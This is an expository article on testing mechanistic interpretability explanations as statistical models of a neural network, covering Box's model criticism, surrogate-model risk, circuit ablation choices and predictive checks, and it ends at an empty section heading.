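# Testing Interpretability Explanations as Statistical Models of a Neural Network

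## What an interpretability explanation claims, and what it means to criticize a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights but don't choose the weights themselves, so they can build a network that translates sentences or recognises animals without knowing how it does so. Interpretability researchers record the numbers a trained network computes between input and output, and propose explanations, which are stated hypotheses about how the network, or part of it, produces a behaviour on some set of inputs.

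Researchers have many ways of producing explanations of neural networks, but *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in that branch of statistics, reports no consensus on how to assess whether an explanation is complete, minimal or generalizable. The survey suggests that statisticians could help. They have long experience of testing simplified models of complicated things, and an explanation of a network is such a model.

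### The parts of a network and explanations of them

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, called activations. The activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same for every input. Each neuron in a layer produces one activation, so a layer of 1,000 neurons produces a list, or vector, of 1,000 activations for each input.

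Most language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attention heads carry information between them. At each token, a head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and brings in a mix of information from them, weighted by relevance.

The simplest explanations concern single neurons. In an image-recognition network, researchers interpreted certain neurons as curve detectors. Each activates strongly when a curve of a particular orientation lies in its part of the image. The researchers then built simple parts by hand and substituted them for the network's own. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites this test as a good way to validate an explanation.

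Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of input at once, though how common this is remains disputed. This mixing led researchers to look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that together correspond to one concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that takes in an activation vector of N numbers and reconstructs it from a longer list of M numbers. Training pushes most of the M numbers to zero on any one input, in the hope that each will track a single concept. This sometimes works very well. One of these numbers tracked whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable more accurately than the dataset's official labels did.

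A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a task. Given the text "After Anna and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to", a good language model continues with "Anna", the indirect object. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of interacting attention heads that underlies this ability as its example of a circuit.

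The most ambitious explanations describe a whole algorithm. For example, researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a twelve-hour clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a strategy from Fourier analysis, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if necessary. Roughly, the network represents each number as a position on a circle, using sines and cosines, and adds two numbers by rotating, which handles the wrap-around automatically. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

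Each of these explanations implies a prediction about how the network will behave on inputs that nobody has tried yet. If a neuron detects curves, it should be active on new photographs of curved objects and inactive on photographs of brick walls. If a group of heads finds the indirect object, disabling those heads should make the network worse at identifying it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires a valid mechanistic explanation to make testable predictions. The predictions also need a scope, which specifies the inputs, network parts and interventions that the explanation covers.

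*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical network that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must be either masculine or feminine. One neuron drives the choice of the masculine article. In the available data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the explanation that the neuron detects doctors and the explanation that it detects men both fit perfectly. The first would mean that the network infers gender from profession, a bias worth fixing, while the second would be harmless. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a single sentence about a woman who is a doctor might, because they predict opposite activations for it.

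Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They argue that validating a hypothesis means testing how well it predicts the network's behaviour. They think the field needs to get better at this, and the first methods they list are predicting a component's activations on different inputs and predicting the effects of altering the network. They treat predicting behaviour in novel situations as a further open problem and as one of the main practical uses of a sound explanation.

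### Criticism and estimation

The statistician George Box worked out what it means to test a model one expects to be imperfect. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), he argued that science needs two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism, and that statisticians kept looking for only one. In estimation, they assume the model is true and use the data to infer its parameters, the adjustable numbers in it. In criticism, they check whether the data could plausibly have come from that model.

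In an example from Box, an analyst is about to run ten trials, each of which succeeds or fails, and expects a success rate of around 0.2. Box expresses that expectation as a prior distribution, a spread of plausible rates centred on 0.2, with about as much weight as twenty earlier trials. The prior and the rules of probability give the chance of every possible number of successes before any trial takes place. Three successes would be unremarkable, but eight would be very odd, because under the model outcomes at least that improbable have a total probability of only 0.0013.

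Estimation would go ahead regardless. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a prior on data, combines a prior centred on 0.2 with an observed rate of 0.8 and returns an updated distribution centred on 0.4, a value that neither the prior nor the data favoured. Nothing in that calculation warns the analyst that something has gone wrong. The warning comes only from comparing the eight successes with what the model had predicted. In symbols, Box writes the model as a joint distribution of the data $y$ and the parameters $\theta$ under assumptions $A$, and splits it in two:

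$$p(y, \theta \mid A) = p(\theta \mid y, A)\; p(y \mid A)$$

Estimation uses the first factor on the right, and criticism uses the second, which is the probability of the data under the model as a whole.

The same problem arises with any method that always returns an answer. Blei (2014) points out in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* that a clustering model will produce clusters from any data, so the clusters are not evidence that the model suits the data. A sparse autoencoder will likewise return a list of candidate features for any activations.

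Criticism is meant to show what to change in a model, as well as whether to reject it. Blei describes a cycle he calls Box's loop, in which analysts build a model, fit it, look for the important ways it fails, revise it and repeat. In one of his examples, analysts modeled the reaction times of people with and without schizophrenia in a psychological task. They simulated data from their fitted model and compared it with the real data on quantities such as the largest and smallest variance among the patients. These quantities would have been difficult to build into the model but were easy to check. The analysts went through four increasingly complex models this way before settling on one to assess on future data.

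Interpretability researchers mostly use the term "validation", but Seth, Murray and Williams (2017), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, prefer "criticism" because nobody can validate a model that is strictly speaking wrong. They also find "checking" too passive, since a person who checks may not expect to find anything.

### Criticizing one model and choosing among several

Seth and colleagues distinguish criticism, which assesses a single model, from model comparison, which identifies the better-fitting of two or more models. Comparison does not replace criticism, because the most probable model on a list may be far less probable than one left off it. Box gives the example of an investigator who considers three models and finds their probabilities given the data to be 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If a fourth model, which the investigator has not thought of, is a thousand times more probable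 than the other three together, including it would lower the third model's probability to about 0.001.

A committed Bayesian could reply that the fourth model should have been on the list, and that the solution is a longer list. Box answers that discovery means finding what nobody had listed. He adds that examining the errors in the third model's predictions would probably have shown that the model was inadequate, and might have given clues to the fourth.

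This problem is acute in interpretability research, where the candidates are only the explanations somebody has happened to think of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open with a case in which two teams studying the same algorithmic task produced seemingly valid explanations of the same network, but with contradictory mechanisms. They ask which of two competing explanations one should prefer. That is a good question, but answering it could mean choosing the better of two bad explanations, so a proper test must also criticize each explanation. Criticism is not enough on its own either. On the translation data above, "detects doctors" and "detects men" would each survive any criticism, and only comparing them shows that the data cannot distinguish between them.

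### Where the randomness comes from

Box's method needs a model that assigns probabilities to data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise define an explanation's accuracy as the probability of the observed data given the explanation. Yet a trained network is, for practical purposes, deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. Even when a language model picks its next word at random, the input fixes the probabilities it picks from. It may therefore seem odd to assign probabilities to values that one could simply compute.

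Explanations concern many inputs, and someone has to choose where those inputs come from. Once they come from a distribution, every activation has a distribution too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore studies the network together with a distribution of inputs that represents the behaviour of interest, and goes on to treat explanations as simpler stand-ins for the network. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) reach a similar position by treating explanations as statistics of a function, summaries like a mean or a median. They allow such a summary to depend on the input distribution as well as on the function.

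Randomness also enters through whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a neuron's activation is exactly $2u + v$, where $u$ measures how much of a certain curve an image contains and $v$ measures its contrast. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 across the images, and they vary independently. An explanation that mentions only curves can predict an activation of $2u$ on average, and the actual activations vary around that prediction with variance 1. The neuron itself is deterministic, but images with the same $u$ differ in contrast, which the explanation ignores. The spread and the best prediction both depend on the collection of images. If curvier images tend to have higher contrast, so that $v$ rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of $u$, the best prediction from curves alone becomes $2.5u$, even though the network's weights are the same.

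In real networks, the leftover part can be large. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Some researchers add "error nodes" to their circuits to hold the difference between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. The two parts then add up to the real activations, but the error nodes contain everything that nobody has explained. A simple linear formula can predict much of this difference from the original activations, so it is not pure noise. Treating it as random is therefore a modelling assumption that criticism can test.

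The remaining source is uncertainty about the explanation's own parameters. Nobody hands the researcher the number 2 in the example; it has to come from data. With 25 images the estimate would typically be off by about 0.2, and with 2,500 by about 0.02. A full prediction for a new image averages over the values of $\theta$ that remain plausible after seeing the data $D$:

$$p(a \mid u, D) = \int p(a \mid u, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\theta$$

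Here $a$ is the activation. More data shrinks the uncertainty about $\theta$ towards zero, but does not reduce the spread that comes from ignoring contrast. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes estimation error, which comes from limited data and arbitrary choices in the analysis, from misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. The curve explanation is incomplete, but that alone does not make it misspecified. It describes these images correctly if it predicts a variance of 1, but not if it predicts a variance of 0.01, no matter how accurate its average prediction is.

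### Which errors should count

An explanation simple enough for a person to use leaves things out, and outside of invented examples it will also get some things wrong. Because we can collect as much data from a network as we want, we can find a statistically clear mismatch in almost any explanation. We therefore have to decide which errors should count against an explanation, since counting all of them would reject almost every explanation and counting none would make testing pointless.

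Blei says the statistician's question is whether a model is "good enough in the ways that matter". What matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone using the translation neuron to look for bias can probably tolerate predictions that are five per cent too high on sentences about male doctors. But if the neuron doesn't activate on sentences about women who are doctors, that seriously undermines the claim that it detects doctors, even if such sentences are so rare in the data that they barely affect the average error.

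## Writing an explanation so that it makes predictions

If a researcher reports that an attention head in a language model "helps with names", almost any data would fit that description. The head might find names earlier in the text, copy them into the output, or stop the model from repeating the wrong one. The description also doesn't specify whether place names count, how often the head should help, or what the model would do without it. Two people could fill in these details differently, run careful tests, and reach opposite conclusions.

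Published explanations have the same problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examines descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One neuron supposedly responds to "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Another supposedly responds to "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which doesn't specify whether it should activate on 1995.

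### A unit that detects years

Suppose researchers claim that one unit in a language model, such as a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, detects four-digit years. To make this vague claim predictive, they write it as a probability distribution over activations or outputs, so that they can simulate data from it.

They first state the scope of the claim. Suppose they limit it to the unit's activations while the model processes English news articles, without anyone altering the network. The claim then doesn't cover computer code, where many four-digit numbers are not years.

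Next they define two variables for the token at position $t$. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the token is a four-digit year and 0 otherwise, and let $f_t$ be 1 if the unit is active (its activation is above zero) and 0 otherwise. This assumes that the model reads each year as a single token. "2000" is a year in "born in 2000" but not in "2000 people", and "1984" may be the title of a novel, so the researchers need a rule that settles such cases without reference to the unit. Otherwise they could classify each ambiguous token in whatever way suits the explanation.

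Then they state what each variable depends on. Here $f_t$ depends only on $z_t$, so the unit should be just as likely to respond to 1850 as to 2015, and to a year in a headline as to one in the last paragraph. This is a much stronger claim than "detects years" first suggests.

The unit won't follow the rule perfectly, so they also need a distribution for what the rule leaves unexplained. They settle on

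$$P(f_t = 1 \mid z_t = 1) = 0.95, \qquad P(f_t = 1 \mid z_t = 0) = 0.01.$$

Finally, they say which quantities they are predicting, such as the share of years on which the unit is active. Bordt and colleagues argue that a statistic is useful as an explanation only if it clearly relates to a question people actually have. They think many scores for the "importance" of input features fail this requirement, because different methods give very different answers to supposedly the same question. The share of years on which the unit is active easily meets the requirement, because it answers the question of how often the unit misses a year.

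Given these two probabilities, the share of active tokens that are years depends on how common years are in the input. In 10,000 tokens that include 100 years, the unit should be active on about 95 years and about 99 other tokens. A researcher who lists the tokens on which the unit is active should find that about half of them are not years, which the label alone would not suggest. This would be no evidence against the explanation, because the two probabilities predict it. If only 10 of the 10,000 tokens are years, the same explanation predicts that about 9 per cent of the active tokens will be years.

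### What the year explanation leaves open

The researchers haven't said how strongly the unit activates, so an activation of 0.1 on every year would fit their claim as well as an activation of 10. To predict strength, they would have to add another distribution, such as one in which activations on years have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.

They have also said nothing about whether the exceptions come singly or in groups. The simplest assumption is that, once we know which tokens are years, the unit's responses to different tokens are independent. If the unit is active on $k_1$ of $n_1$ years and $k_0$ of $n_0$ other tokens, the probability of the whole record is then

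$$0.95^{k_1}\, 0.05^{\,n_1-k_1}\; 0.01^{k_0}\, 0.99^{\,n_0-k_0}.$$

But suppose the data contain ten articles with ten years mentioned in each, and the unit responds either to every year in an article or to none, with a 5 per cent chance of none. Each year still has a 0.95 chance of activating the unit, but the chance that the unit misses 20 or more of the 100 years is now about 9 per cent, compared with about one in ten million if the responses were independent. Missing 20 years would therefore be strong evidence against the independent version of the explanation but unremarkable under the grouped version, and "active with probability 0.95" is compatible with both.

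The explanation also doesn't specify how the unit affects the model's output. The two probabilities would be the same even if no later part of the network used the unit's activation. A claim that the model uses this unit to write about dates needs its own variables, such as next-token probabilities, and its scope has to include interventions on the unit.

### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general framework for this kind of exercise, partly because standard methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. In this framework, each explanation is a surrogate model, a stand-in for the network that is used to answer a chosen set of questions about it. These questions, which the paper calls causal queries, can be about the network's normal operation, such as how often a unit is active on years, or about interventions,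 such as what the network would output if someone set an activation to a given value.

An interpretability task then consists of three choices, which the paper writes as a triple $(\mu, \mathcal{E}, D)$:

- $\mu$ is a distribution over queries, and fixes which questions the explanation must answer and how much each one counts.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is the class of admissible explanations, for example all circuits in the network or all linear classifiers on one layer.
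- $D$ measures the error between the explanation's answer and the network's.

Write $\mathfrak{C}$ for the network together with its input distribution, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the true answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ for the answer from explanation $e$. The population risk of $e$ is its average error over queries:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\, D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \,\big]$$

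The best explanation is the one in $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk. If that risk is still high, the class is misspecified, and searching it further won't help. In practice, researchers estimate the risk from a finite sample of queries and answer each query from a finite sample of inputs.

Several familiar scores fit this form. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off the network's activations. Its accuracy is one minus the risk when each query asks for that property and $D$ counts wrong answers. Interchange-intervention accuracy is one minus the risk when each query replaces an activation with one from another input and $D$ counts wrongly predicted outputs.

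The choice of $\mu$ can greatly change a rule's risk. Suppose the year unit behaves as the researchers say, and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. On text where 1 per cent of tokens are years, the rule "active exactly on years" has a risk of 0.0104, and the rule "never active" has a risk of 0.0194, so both look excellent. If half of the queries are about years, the risks are 0.03 and 0.48, respectively.

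The choice of $\mu$ can also determine whether there is a single best explanation. In the paper's example, the input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits, with any node outside the circuit set to 0. If the only query is what the network outputs for each input, then the circuits containing just $A$, just $B$, or both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, because they have identical roles.

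Interventions can distinguish the circuits. Forcing $A$ to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only $B$ predicts that the output will still equal $X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains. The right interventions are obvious here because the network is so small. The paper notes that finding them in large networks is an open problem.

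The framework doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a task on which their favourite explanation performs best. They are only expected to report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. The framework also isn't meant for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, or for studies of what human users understand.

### From errors to probabilities

A low risk shows that an explanation's answers are close to the network's on average. It does not say how probable the observed data are under the explanation, which is what Box's kind of criticism needs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sketches a Bayesian version that would supply this. Researchers would put a prior $\pi(e)$ on the admissible explanations, perhaps favouring simple ones, and update it on the recorded data $\mathcal{T}_n$:

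$$\pi(e \mid \mathcal{T}_n) \propto P(\mathcal{T}_n \mid e)\, \pi(e)$$

If several explanations fit equally well, the posterior stays spread across them. The paper leaves both factors on the right unspecified. It describes the likelihood $P(\mathcal{T}_n \mid e)$ as a model of how explanation $e$ generates the data, but does not explain how to obtain one from a circuit or an algorithm, which is the hard part. An explanation that gives one exact number for each activation assigns zero probability to any data that differ from it, even in the third decimal place, so almost every explanation of a real network would have a likelihood of zero.

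The usual remedy is to assume a distribution for the errors, but the conclusions can depend heavily on which one is assumed. Suppose two explanations predict the same 100 activations with mean squared errors of 1.0 and 1.1, and we assume the errors are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. The data are then $e^{5/\sigma^2}$ times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, which is about 148 times if $\sigma^2$ is 1 and 3.5 times if it is 4. If the 100 activations are really ten activations that each occur ten times in near-identical sentences, the ratio for $\sigma^2 = 1$ drops from 148 to about 1.6. Because the ratio changes this much while the errors stay the same size, the error distribution needs as much justification as the rest of the explanation, and researchers should choose it before they look at the test data.

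### Verbal labels

Huang and colleagues turn a verbal label into one of two precise claims. The first is that a neuron activates on all the strings the label refers to, and on no others. To test this, they represent the label's meaning as a finite set of strings, so "years between 2000 and 2003" might become "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". They had to decide that "between" includes both ends, and they remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". They suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

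The all-and-only claim is the year example with its probabilities set to 1 and 0, so a single exception refutes it. One real description in their study was "years, specifically four-digit years". The neuron was active on 1959 in a sentence about Castro taking power, but not on 2003 in a phrase about re-entry, and it was also active in a sentence about revamping a website. The label is therefore false if taken literally. Such exceptions are unsurprising, but it is useful to know how often they occur, so the predictive form needs probabilities.

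Their second claim is causal. A model that can do the task completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the neuron carries the year, then setting it to its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The two claims are independent enough that anyone writing a label needs to specify which one they mean. Huang and colleagues also point out that two neurons labeled "numerical values" could have different functions, one detecting a number and the other comparing two numbers.

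A causal claim can also specify whether the strength of an activation matters. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) considers the claim that a neuron's value is above some threshold if and only if the current token is a variable that contains a string. If this fully describes the neuron, then replacing a value above the threshold with any other such value that occurs in normal use should not affect performance. In the year example, a researcher who thinks that only $f_t$ matters must likewise predict that any active value can replace any other without affecting performance.

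### Circuits

A circuit seems closer to making predictions than a label does, because it is already part of a working program. To run it, though, someone has to choose the inputs it receives from the parts of the network outside it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit together with a "patching setting", which specifies what to replace and where the replacement values come from.

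Replacing a part's activation in this way is called ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the main options. Researchers can set the activation to zero, to its mean over some collection of inputs, to its value on another input (an activation swap), or to whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance. Zero may sound like the neutral choice, but there is no reason to expect the network to treat it as neutral. For the mean, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the output of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

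$$C(x) = M\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = \mathbb{E}_{d}[v(d)])\ \text{for every } v \text{ outside } C\big),$$

where $v(d)$ is the activation of part $v$ on input $d$, and "do" means forcing the activation to that value.

A circuit's predictions can depend on what replaces the parts of the network it leaves out. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when $a + b$ is greater than 5, and $b$ is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The proposed circuit contains $a$ but not $b$. When $a$ is 3, setting $b$ to zero gives a total of 3, so the circuit predicts "no". Setting $b$ to its mean of 3 gives 6, so the circuit predicts "yes", even though $b$ is never 3 in the real network. Using the value of $b$ from a random input gives "yes" half the time. These are three different explanations, even though they share the same circuit diagram.

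Swapping gives a distribution of outputs, which a predictive form requires. But it assumes that the removed part is independent of the parts that remain. If $b$ is always 4 when $a$ is 3, the network always outputs "yes" on such inputs, and the circuit is wrong to predict "yes" only half the time.

The choice of replacement values also affects results on real circuits. For the indirect-object circuit, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that swapped activations gave systematically lower faithfulness scores than mean activations. It concludes that the algorithm a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation method. If so, the replacement values are part of the explanation and should be stated along with the list of heads.

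### Algorithms matched to network parts

An explanation that describes a whole algorithm makes predictions about every intermediate step as well as the output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) specify these predictions in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They divide the network $t$ and the proposed algorithm $h$ into the same number of steps. The network works with vectors and the algorithm with symbols, so each step $i$ also needs two translations. The abstraction $\alpha_i$ turns activations into symbols, and the concretization $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into activations.

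Each of their four main axioms requires an equality to hold, at every step, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on a random input $x$. In the table, $t_{\le i}$ means the network's first $i$ steps and $t_{>i}$ means the rest of the network. The subscripts on $h$ work the same way.

| Axiom | Required equality | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ | Run from the start, the algorithm reaches the same state as the network |
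| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$ | Given the network's previous state, the algorithm gets the next one right |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ | Replacing all steps up to $i$ with the algorithm leaves the output the same |
| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ | Replacing only step $i$ leaves the output the same |

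The prefix axioms are there because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the full sequence could be wrong on as many as half of the inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer they had trained to solve a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The input is a list of ten clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", with up to five true-or-false variables, and the network has to determine whether any assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. According to their explanation, the first layer parses the text into clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test the clauses against various assignments, and the network answers yes if any of these neurons is active.

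The researchers had two explanations of what the 34 neurons do. In the simpler one, each neuron activates if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula, while the other uses decision trees to allow more complicated rules. The simpler version got the pattern of active neurons wrong on up to 31 per cent of formulas, compared with 18 per cent for the decision trees. But when the researchers replaced the network's steps with the algorithm's, the simpler version changed the final answer on only 0.3 per cent of formulas, compared with 1.3 per cent for the trees. Which version is better therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict the neurons or the answer, so the researchers have to state the goal.

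The translations matter as much as the replacement values do for circuits. To get those low figures, the researchers had to set each active neuron to 2, although they counted any activation above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, the simpler version changed the answer on about 13 per cent of formulas, and the decision trees did so on about 25 per cent. So "active or not" does not fully describe what the later layer uses from these neurons.

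The definition of "equal" also needs care. In the modular addition network, the algorithm's intermediate values are continuous, so requiring exact equality would be impractical. Palumbo and colleagues counted two states of the second step as equal if they had the same effects downstream, and found a perfect match. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate for that step was 100 per cent. They acknowledge that the looser definition removes variation that doesn't affect the answer, but also weakens the test of what happens inside the network.

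The axioms are stricter than the population risk in one respect. The risk is an average, so an algorithm that always gets nine of its ten steps right and gets the other wrong half the time has an average error of 5 per cent. The axioms would give it an $\epsilon$ of at least 50 per cent. But they only bound how often a mismatch occurs. They don't predict which inputs will produce one, or whether it will involve one of the 34 neurons or all of them. To predict this, the researchers would have to add a distribution over the algorithm's errors, as in the year example.

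In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also want an explanation to match each component, but without using that distribution. They measure an explanation by its length in bits plus the number of bits needed to correct it to match the network. They argue that because the network is fully known and not random, a researcher can set a tolerance for the errors and look for the shortest explanation within it. Counting length is an advantage because it penalises an explanation that patches the year rule with a list of 300 exceptions. But a tolerance only limits the size of the errors, so a researcher cannot use it to judge whether 20 missed years out of 100 is bad luck or a sign that the explanation is wrong.

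## Running a predictive check on held-out data

The researchers who claim that a unit detects years predict that it will be active on a year with probability 0.95 and on any other token with probability 0.01. To test these probabilities, they run the language model on 10,000 tokens from news articles that they did not use to find the unit or choose the probabilities. Of these tokens, 200 are years.

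The researchers first simulate 10,000 records from the explanation. In each record, they mark the unit as active with probability 0.95 for each of the 200 years and with probability 0.01 for each of the 9,800 other tokens. They then compute a discrepancy statistic, such as the number of years on which the unit is active, for every simulated record and for the real one. The simulated values form the reference distribution, and the researchers check where the real value falls within it. Statisticians usually report the result as a p-value, the share of simulated values at least as extreme as the real one.

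In the simulations, the unit is active on an average of 190 of the 200 years, with a standard deviation of 3.1. In the real data it is active on only 170, about 6.5 standard deviations below that average. Under the explanation, a count this low has a probability of roughly one in ten million, so 10,000 simulations would almost certainly not produce one. The explanation fits the other tokens even worse. It predicts that the unit will be active on 98 of them, with a standard deviation of 9.8, but the unit is active on 240.

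If the unit's responses to different tokens are independent, both probabilities are wrong, and better estimates would be 0.85 for years and 0.024 for other tokens. This matters to anyone using the unit to find years, because only 41 per cent of the tokens that activate it are years, whereas the explanation predicts 66 per cent. The unit is still far more likely to be active on a year than on another token, so the data support the vague claim that it "detects years" but not the precise version.

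### Choosing a reference distribution

The year explanation included values for both of its probabilities. Usually researchers have to estimate some of an explanation's parameters and then decide which parameter values to use in the simulations.

Box's answer, in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), was to draw them from the prior. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the probability of data $x$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi(\theta)$ for the prior. The reference distribution is then the prior predictive distribution:

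$$m_{\text{prior}}(x) = \int f(x;\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Box's ten trials, in which eight successes were very improbable, are an example of this check. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, object that a poor prior can make an excellent model look suspect. A vague prior can also hide a poor model's faults. If the researchers consider every activation rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, then every count from 0 to 200 active years is equally likely too, and no count could surprise them.

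Guttman in 1967, and later Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, used the posterior instead, which covers the parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data:

$$m_{\text{post}}(x \mid x_{\text{obs}}) = \int f(x;\theta)\,\pi(\theta \mid x_{\text{obs}})\,d\theta$$

This posterior predictive check works with vague priors, and it is easy to run because software for fitting Bayesian models already produces draws from the posterior. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, think it is probably the most widely used predictive check.

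Its weakness is that it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. If the researchers estimate the activation rate from the 200 years, they get about 0.85. They then simulate counts centred on about 170, so the real count of 170 falls in the middle. The same would happen if the unit had been active on 100 years, or on 30, so the p-value is always close to 0.5.

The problem can also arise when the statistic doesn't look like something the model has fitted. In an example from Bayarri and Berger, the model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance, and the statistic is the distance of the measurements' average from 0. If the four measurements are 9.9, 10, 10 and 10.1, they are obviously not centred on 0, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value below one in a million. But with the mean fixed at 0, the model can fit these measurements only with a standard deviation of about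 10. The average then has a standard deviation of about 5, so an average of 10 is only two standard deviations from 0. Moving the measurements further from 0 increases the estimated standard deviation in proportion, so with four measurements the posterior predictive p-value never falls below 0.12.

Their preferred remedy, the partial posterior predictive check, removes the contribution of the observed statistic $t_{\text{obs}}$ from the posterior before simulating:

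$$\pi(\theta \mid x_{\text{obs}} \setminus t_{\text{obs}}) \propto f(x_{\text{obs}} \mid t_{\text{obs}};\theta)\,\pi(\theta)$$

In the example, this means estimating the variance from how far the measurements lie from their own average, which gives exactly the p-value of the t-test. In more complicated models, the conditional probability on the right can be hard to compute.

### Calibration and power

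Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, worked out how these p-values behave in large samples. They want a p-value to be calibrated, meaning that it is uniformly distributed when the model is right, so that it falls below 0.05 in 5 per cent of cases and below 0.5 in half of them. They compare an uncalibrated p-value to a temperature reported as 30 degrees without specifying Celsius or Fahrenheit.

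Their result covers statistics that are approximately normal in large samples. Let $\sigma^2$ be the statistic's variance, scaled for sample size, and let $\Omega$ be the part of that variance it shares with the parameter estimates. When the model is right, the posterior predictive p-value behaves like

$$p = 1 - \Phi(Q), \qquad Q \sim N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2 - \Omega}{\sigma^2 + \Omega}\right),$$

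where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the expected value of the statistic does not depend on the parameters, $\Omega$ is 0 and the p-value is calibrated. If the fit completely determines the statistic, as with the count of active years, $\Omega$ equals $\sigma^2$ and the p-value is always 0.5. In between, p-values bunch around 0.5. When $\Omega$ is half of $\sigma^2$, a researcher who rejects models with p-values below 0.05 will reject a correct model only 0.2 per cent of the time.

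The posterior predictive check raises fewer false alarms, but it can also have low power, meaning a low probability of rejecting a wrong model. In one of the regression examples from Robins and colleagues, its power can fall below 5 per cent in a setting where the partial posterior check has a power of 80 per cent. The result depends on the correlation between the variable the model fits and the variable the statistic tests, which few readers of a p-value would know. A posterior predictive p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable when the correlation is 0, but when the correlation is 0.99, a correct model would produce a value that low less than once in a billion times.

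Some Bayesians reject this objection. Gelman (2010) maintains that the check does not use the data twice, because it conditions on them once, as all Bayesian inference does. Gelman grants that the distribution of the p-values raises a practical concern, but also cites the argument that a posterior predictive p-value is a valid posterior probability whether or not it is uniform. That is true, since the 0.12 above is the probability, under the fitted model, of an average at least that far from 0. But it does not reveal that the model is badly wrong, which is what the check was meant to find out. Box accepted Bayesian methods for estimation but thought that checking a model needed a frequentist justification, which depends on how a procedure performs over repeated samples.

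*Rejoinder* (2000), Bayarri and Berger's reply to commentators on their article, describes a stricter view from the statistician Michael Evans. He argued that the only way to avoid using data twice is to split them into two independent subsets, fit the model to one and test it on the other.

### The holdout predictive check

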